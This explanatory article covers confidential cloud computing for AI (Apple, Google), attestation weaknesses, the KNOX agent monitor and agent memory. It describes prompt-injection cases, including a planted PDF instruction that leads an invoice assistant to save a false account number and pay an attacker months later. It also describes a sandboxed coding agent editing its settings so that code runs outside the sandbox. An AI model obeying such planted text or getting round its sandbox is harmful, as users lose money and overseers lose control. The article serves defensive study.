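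### A request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area of a computer. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so the machine's operating system and hypervisor cannot read it. Remote attestation lets outsiders check which software is running inside. The hardware computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified.

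Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It built the original servers with its own chips and the security hardware it uses in phones. A request goes through these steps:

1. The device prepares the request. The routing information leaves out the user's identity, and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying who sent it. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address.
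2. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the work, proposes a small group of servers. Because it doesn't know who is asking, it cannot steer a particular person's requests to a server that an attacker controls.
3. The device checks each server's certificate and the signed fingerprint of its software. It accepts a server only if the fingerprint matches a release in a public log, from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.
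4. The device encrypts the request so that only the accepted servers can read it. The load balancer does not have the keys.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
6. The server deletes the request. It also chooses new random disk keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, so Apple's engineers have no tool for looking at a request, even in an emergency.

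Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect, but it allows itself up to 90 days to do so after a release enters the log. A phone may therefore trust a version that no outsider has examined. If Apple released software that copied users' data, the log would preserve evidence of the release but would not prevent it.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres for its most demanding features, including agents that use tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA chips, and Apple must still approve the software they run. Apple planned to phase in the protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

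### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar system in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* announced its use for Magic Cue suggestions and Recorder app summaries on Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that a request passes through an outside relay to a server in a trusted execution environment based on AMD processors, and then to Google's own AI chips, which have comparable protections. The servers check each other's attestations before exchanging data and discard the data when the session ends.

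In the version that Anderson and colleagues reviewed, the phone relied on Google to check attestations. The phone encrypted the request with a public key built into its software. A Google key store used the matching private key only for a server that another Google system, Borg Prime, had checked and approved.

After 100 person-days of work, Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee. Google as an organisation could still access the data, for example by having Borg Prime approve a server that sends copies elsewhere. They considered this unavoidable because whoever builds the chips can always add a hidden way to extract data. They knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had omitted. Google commissioned the review, which excluded the AMD-based platform and the phone apps.

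Google has since reduced how much trust is required. In September 2026 it published a tamper-proof record of its server software and a new independent audit. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that phones will be able to verify the software before sending personal data. Google Cloud also offers other developers tools for building apps that send prompts only to an attested server.

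### What attestation leaves to trust

A valid attestation shows that particular software is running on genuine hardware, but that software may still have flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reported in July that a researcher had earned a $150,000 bounty for finding a path traversal flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Such a flaw lets a request reach files outside the intended folder. The discovery also counts in the system's favour, because Apple publishes the software and pays bounties so that outsiders will find such mistakes.

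Hardware protections can also fail. *TEE.fail*, a project by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix, attacked the server processors on which many of these systems depend. It used a device placed between a processor and its memory to record the encrypted data passing between them. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data in the same memory location always produces the same encrypted text, and the resulting patterns revealed secret keys.

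These included the keys that sign attestations. As SecurityWeek explains, an attacker with such keys can also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips and run a model without protection. A user's device would accept the signature as valid and send its data to the unprotected machine.

The attack requires physical access to a server, so it matters most where users distrust the people who run the data centre. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix. To reduce the risk of tampered hardware, Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger of all the machines it uses in Google's data centres. It also requires attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, so a key stolen from one vendor's chip should not be enough to forge the attestation.

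Apple takes detailed images of the components in each of its own servers before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server arrives. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), a report involving the accounting firm Ernst & Young, covers the controls on this preparation from May 2025 to April 2026.

Encryption also leaves the timing of messages visible. Duddu and colleagues cite research in which the timing of an agent's activity revealed the structure of its task and the tools it called. Someone watching the invoice assistant's traffic might learn that it had made a payment, but not the amount. Anderson and colleagues found that the relay that hides Google users' addresses has a timing weakness that could identify a user under particular conditions. They rated it hard to exploit, and Google argues that the traffic of many simultaneous users hides any one person's requests.

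None of this hardware controls what an agent does with the data it can read. A planted instruction works just as well inside a trusted execution environment. If the agent follows an instruction to email a contract to a stranger, it sends the contract with a tool it has permission to use.

### KNOX: recording an agent's actions for regulators

KNOX, by Duddu and colleagues, runs both the agent and a monitor of its actions inside a trusted execution environment. It is designed for "regulatory sandboxes", the supervised programmes that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up so that companies can test AI systems before release. A company may not want to give a regulator its model, and a regulator may not want to rely on the company's account of what the model did. With KNOX, the model stays inside the trusted execution environment, and the regulator receives a signed record of its actions.

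Duddu and colleagues assume that an attacker can alter the outside material the agent reads, such as web pages and emails. They also assume that the server's operating system and hypervisor may be hostile, but that the processor and AI chip are genuine and nobody physically tampers with them. Their threat model covers open-weight models from trusted public sources, which fits poorly with the aim of protecting a company's secret model, and they did not test a secret model.

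A task goes through KNOX as follows:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes an exact sequence of tool calls, and KNOX adds the applicable privacy laws, the system calls that those tools need and any conditions for stopping.
2. A second model, the executor, does the work and reads the untrusted material.
3. The monitor compares each proposed tool call with the next one in the plan. The tool, its arguments and its position must all match.
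4. If a call discloses personal information, a judging model decides whether the disclosure complies with the law. Filters in the kernel separately restrict what a tool can do once it is running.
5. KNOX records every action and decision, including refusals.

The record is a chain of hashes. If *m*ᵢ is the hash of entry *i*, then the chain's value after that entry is

*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *m*ᵢ)

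where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the pieces together. Each value depends on all earlier entries, so changing, removing or reordering any of them changes the final value. The hardware signs a summary of the whole record once, and several regulators can check it independently.

In tests with simulated tools, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every call that followed it, as an exact comparison should. However, the monitor could not inspect actions inside a running tool. In 100 cases of forbidden system calls, it stopped only 74 without the kernel filters, while KNOX stopped all 100 with them.

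The judging model was less reliable. The table shows how well it applied the EU privacy law GDPR and the US health privacy law HIPAA when different executors disclosed information.

| Executor | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 100% | 90% |

The checks and signatures added less than 1% to the running time. One hardware signature takes about four milliseconds, while the models take seconds or minutes. The 1% figure excludes the slowdown from using a trusted execution environment, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks.

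The exact plan makes KNOX a poor fit for everyday work. Taken literally, its rule would block the invoice assistant's payment, because the planner cannot know an account number that appears only in the PDF. Duddu and colleagues accept blocked tasks like this because a regulator needs evidence about the agent's behaviour more than it needs completed tasks. A regulator might approve an agent only if the share of blocked actions stayed below some limit.

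The evidence is also incomplete, because the hardware's signature covers the list of permitted system calls but does not directly prove that KNOX installed the filters that enforce it. Duddu and colleagues leave that proof for future work. They also say that KNOX's guarantees would apply only once manufacturers have defended their chips against physical attacks like TEE.fail.

### How a planted instruction survives the session

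Private Cloud Compute keeps no user data after it answers, but many agents store data so that users don't have to repeat themselves. Anthropic's list of such data includes saved memories, project instruction files such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, work folders, and the files scheduled agents use to track their progress. An agent reloads this material each time it starts, including any instructions an attacker has planted in it.

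Suppose the invoice assistant reads an emailed PDF with a false notice that a supplier has changed banks, and saves the new account number as a note. The user later deletes the email. A month afterwards, the harness loads the note together with the user's own preferences, and the assistant pays the attacker. A scanner that checks incoming email doesn't catch this, because the false number now comes from the assistant's own memory. Much the same happened in the study by Peters-Gill and colleagues, where untrusted text was treated as trusted after passing from one agent to another.

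Anthropic compares this to conventional hacking, in which an intruder leaves something behind to keep access to a computer. The comparison is closest for coding agents, whose settings can contain commands as well as text. If a sandboxed Claude Code session can change certain settings, it can add scripts, permission rules or MCP servers that take effect outside the sandbox the next time the user opens the program.

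Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks changes to several of these files by default. But Claude Code needs to write to its own settings folder to work, so users have to find and block the remaining dangerous files in it themselves.

### How private facts resurface

An agent's memory can also leak information without an attacker. In March, the invoice assistant might note that the employee who approves payments is in hospital, so that it can send approvals to someone else. If a supplier asks in June why its spring invoices were late, the assistant could mention the hospital stay in its reply. Under the theory of contextual integrity, it was appropriate to store this fact to redirect approvals, but not to share it with the supplier.

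Shared memory also caused the leak in Wu and colleagues' IsolateGPT experiments, where an airline's app received a user's health details.

### Separating, reviewing and deleting memories

IsolateGPT separates memories by app, at some cost in convenience.

Google plans to separate memories by user in Private AI Compute. Until now, the system has erased everything at the end of a task. Google says workarounds, such as keeping a list of facts about the user, don't give an assistant enough context. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) therefore announced a lasting memory that works across devices.

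According to Pogorelec, each user's memory will be stored in encrypted form on Google's servers, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When the model has to use the memory, the device will connect to a protected area on a server. That area will decrypt the data, handle the request, save anything new and encrypt the data again. Google suggests that a user could look at assembly instructions through smart glasses and later open them on a laptop, but it presents this as a possibility, not a current feature.

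This design should keep one user's memories away from other users and from Google's staff. It does not by itself separate a user's medical questions from their travel bookings, and a continuous assistant is convenient partly because it combines them. Encryption also does not remove a planted instruction, because the server decrypts it along with the genuine notes.

Checking what enters memory would address both problems, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Anthropic expects wider use of classifiers that scan stored material at the start of a session, but gives no figures for their accuracy. Reviewing changes as the agent makes them can miss some. For example, Claude Code's auto mode exempts most edits to project files from review, so it might not check memories that an agent keeps there.

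A person can also review the notes, as Anthropic recommends for files that an agent could change during an unattended run. But a reviewer who reads "this supplier's account number is now 4471" would have to look up the real number to notice the fraud.

Deleting everything after each task is the most dependable protection, at least on the server. A planted instruction cannot remain on one of Apple's servers between requests if the server keeps nothing, although the user's device may still store the conversation and send it again. Claude.ai likewise discards the files in its code-running environment after each session. The drawback is that the agent loses continuity between tasks, which led Google to add a memory.

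Expiry dates on the agent's notes are a compromise. They limit how long a false note can do harm or a private fact can resurface, but a false note that lasts a month can still redirect a monthly payment. Deleting a note does not remove any copies the agent has made in summaries, emails or other files, and a copy may also remain in the logs.

### Keeping logs without keeping everyone's data

Suppose the finance team discovers in November that the assistant has been paying a false account since August. A list of tool calls would give the dates, amounts and account number. To find out where the number came from, an investigator would need the text the assistant had read, including the PDF and the assistant's saved notes. The same text might contain the message about the employee in hospital. Deleting all of it after 30 days would protect her privacy but destroy the evidence.

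Only logs and measurements whose format Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave its servers. Google blocks data from leaving through logs and crash reports by default, and it collects usage statistics only in anonymous, aggregate form. Crash reports are a weak point because they can contain whatever was in memory when a program failed. According to Anderson and colleagues, Google removes as much user data as possible from these reports and requires more than one person to authorise access.

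These rules suit a provider that mainly needs to know whether its servers are working, but they would not help the finance team, which needs to reconstruct what one agent did for one user. A company with that need has to keep its own records, such as the event logs that Anthropic lets administrators collect from Claude Cowork.

KNOX prioritises evidence. Its record includes the actual tool calls and their results, which may contain personal data, and regulators verify it by recomputing each entry's hash from its content. Deleting someone's details at their request would make this verification fail.

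Logs can also protect privacy. GAAP, for example, relies on its record of past disclosures to warn users about later ones. But a log that preserves an attacker's text can spread the attack. After its staff shared a working malicious prompt on Slack, Anthropic concluded that its investigation tools had become possible targets too.

A company can reduce the conflict by keeping the list of the assistant's actions longer than the text that led to them. Saved memories make it hard to choose how long to keep that text, because a false note saved from a PDF may cause its first bad payment months after the assistant read the file.
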